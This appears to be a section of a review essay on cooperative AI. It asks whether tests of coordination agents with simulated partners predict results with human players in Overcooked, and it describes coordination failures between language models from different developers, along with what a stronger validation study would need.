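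Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study in 2026 to test CECP, the method that trains with varied partners in varied kitchens. They recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 through an online platform and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six methods. For each game, they randomly picked one of the method's eight training runs, so the result didn't depend on a single run. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi. It had also come first with imitations and in cross-play.

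The study also suggests that simulated training partners resemble people in some ways. CECP's network predicts the next state of the game, and Zhang and colleagues used this to obtain predictions of its partner's movements. With human partners, these predictions were better than chance, and they were more accurate in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from the network's internal activity whether a simulated partner came from early, middle or late in training. When they applied it to games with people, those classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average. The match was loose, but it supports including training partners with a range of skill.

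In both studies, the method that did best with simulated partners also did best with people. If results with simulated partners had no predictive value, this would happen one time in 24. This figure overstates the evidence, because a method that does best with simulated partners and then fails with people is less likely to appear in a paper.

Loo and colleagues' three kinds of cooperator scored quite differently with XPM-WM's simulated partners, but much the same with 40 people. Loo and colleagues take this as a sign that the populations were about equally diverse. Another explanation is that people rarely behaved in the ways that had made the cooperators' scores differ in simulation, in which case the simulated test would be a poor guide to their scores with people.

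### Scores and preferences

In ZSC-Eval's study, people's rankings of the agents generally agreed with the scores, but the design encouraged this agreement. Players learned from the instructions that they would rank the agents by performance, saw the current score on the screen, and earned a bonus of 5 yuan for scoring 160 or more with any agent in a kitchen. The final form asked about the agents' ability to cooperate, but by then players had good reason to judge it by the scores.

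After playing with each agent, participants in the UPD study answered seven questions, including whether it adapted, got in the way or was frustrating. UPD's lead in points over each rival was statistically significant, as was its lead in the combined ratings. On the individual questions, its lead was significant for most, but not all. The answers were closely related (Cronbach's α, a measure of such consistency, was 0.94), so players may have been expressing one general impression seven times, in which case the survey reveals little about what they liked. Zhang and colleagues' participants also gave the best ratings to the highest-scoring method, CECP, which they found more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

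These studies therefore show little conflict between scores and preferences, but partners can still score well without cooperating, as Biswas and colleagues warned. *Beyond Partner Diversity* tries to avoid this problem in its human study by using kitchens, some with three cooks, where a high score is meant to require coordination. However, one of the kitchens is Asymmetric Advantages, whose standard version doesn't require two cooks.

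Loo and colleagues selected people who plated dishes, picked up onions or moved around much more or less than average, and checked how far their teams' results differed from those of all players. Results varied least with XPM-WM's cooperator, although its average score was similar to the others'. Someone with unusual habits might reasonably prefer such an agent. But people who plate more dishes may also be better players, so part of the variation could reflect skill rather than preference.

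### People learn during the test

A frozen test partner does not learn from one game to the next, whereas a person gets used to the agent. The agent that does best with frozen partners may therefore not be the one that does best with people. For example, an agent with one rigid routine may fail with a frozen partner that has a different routine, yet do well with a person who notices the routine and adapts to it.

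How much a person can learn about an agent depends on how long they play together. Zhang and colleagues gave people 200 steps with each agent. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used single games of 2,400 steps, or four minutes, partly to show how well teams adapt within a game and partly to reduce the effect of chance. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight games in a row with each agent, on a version of ZSC-Eval's platform modified for repeated play. A simulated test could predict people's results well in the first minute of a game but badly by the fourth. Researchers could check this by comparing the test's ranking of agents with people's results at several points in a long game.

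### Language models from different developers

An agent may also have to work with machines that its designer didn't train. Language models from different companies are a convenient example, because no researcher created them for a partner population.

The most thorough test is in *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Two models have to find a route through a maze on a 6-by-6 grid. Each receives a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The models can write to each other freely, but they must agree on every move. Another model then reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route. The score is essentially the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered, so 1 means they reached the goal.

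Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves, and some of them in mixed pairs that each played at least 50 games. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy than alone, even when the single model had to combine the same two half-maps. In one game, one copy of Grok-3 gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. Copies of a language model have to settle such a convention in conversation, whereas a reinforcement learning agent would normally share it with its copy because the two learned it together.

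A model's result with a copy of itself also poorly predicted its result with other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better when paired with a copy than when paired with each other. Flash-Lite gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1, but did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from its own family. A test that uses several models from one company could therefore overrate that company's agents, just as duplicate partners distort other tests.

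Scores also depended on which model wrote first. The pair of o3, the stronger model, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when it wrote second. As the first writer, o3 set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing information, but as the second it partly copied its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 also helped two weaker models that then continued without it, although o3 had seen only half the map. Agreeing on a convention at the start was evidently a large part of the difficulty.

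*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams of three models with the average for the same models when each was teamed with copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, but most scored higher on the basic tasks. Some of the teams contained the same models in different roles, so the six results aren't independent.

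In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in Hanabi with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between those averages. These models were far more compatible than Cui and colleagues' Hanabi agents, which were deliberately made incompatible. Language models were probably all trained on much the same human advice about Hanabi, which would give them shared conventions. No such advice exists for Hayler and colleagues' lamp game, where the models misunderstood each other.

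None of these three experiments tested a cooperator trained with a partner population, so they can't show whether diversity in training helps with independently built partners. They do show that such partners can fail in ways that frozen partners in a cooking game don't, such as misreading a coordinate or adopting a partner's poor style of communication.

### What a decisive validation would need

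Rankings of many more methods would be the most useful new evidence. By a standard approximation, researchers need about 30 methods for a good chance of distinguishing a test whose true correlation with human results is 0.9 from one whose true correlation is 0.6. Fewer might be enough if the two tests tend to make the same errors. Even publishing all seven ranks from ZSC-Eval's study would help, because with seven methods a correlation of about 0.79 is significant at the 5% level.

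Much of the material for such a test already exists. Wang and colleagues trained cooperators with five population methods at three population sizes each, and with self-play and E3T, giving 17 cooperators in each of nine kitchens. If 145 people again played 14 games each, every combination of cooperator and kitchen would get about 13 games. That is too few to rank each cooperator precisely, but enough to show whether simulated scores predict human scores across many different tasks. Cooperators trained by the same method at different population sizes would probably behave alike, so the 17 would not be fully independent.

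Researchers should publish the simulated predictions before people play, and predict the size of the differences between agents as well as their ranking. Overrating an agent by five soups matters far more than swapping two agents that differ by half a soup. Researchers could also split the players into two random groups and compare the groups' rankings. If these agree only moderately, even a perfect simulated test probably wouldn't match either one closely.

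The players should come from the group that will use the agent. ZSC-Eval's participants were all between 18 and 35, and nearly half had played the commercial *Overcooked* game. Wang and colleagues mention care robots as a possible application, but a test with university volunteers is weak evidence of how older or disabled people would work with one. If the agent will work with other companies' software, researchers would instead sample the systems then in use, let either side start, and repeat the test as those systems change.
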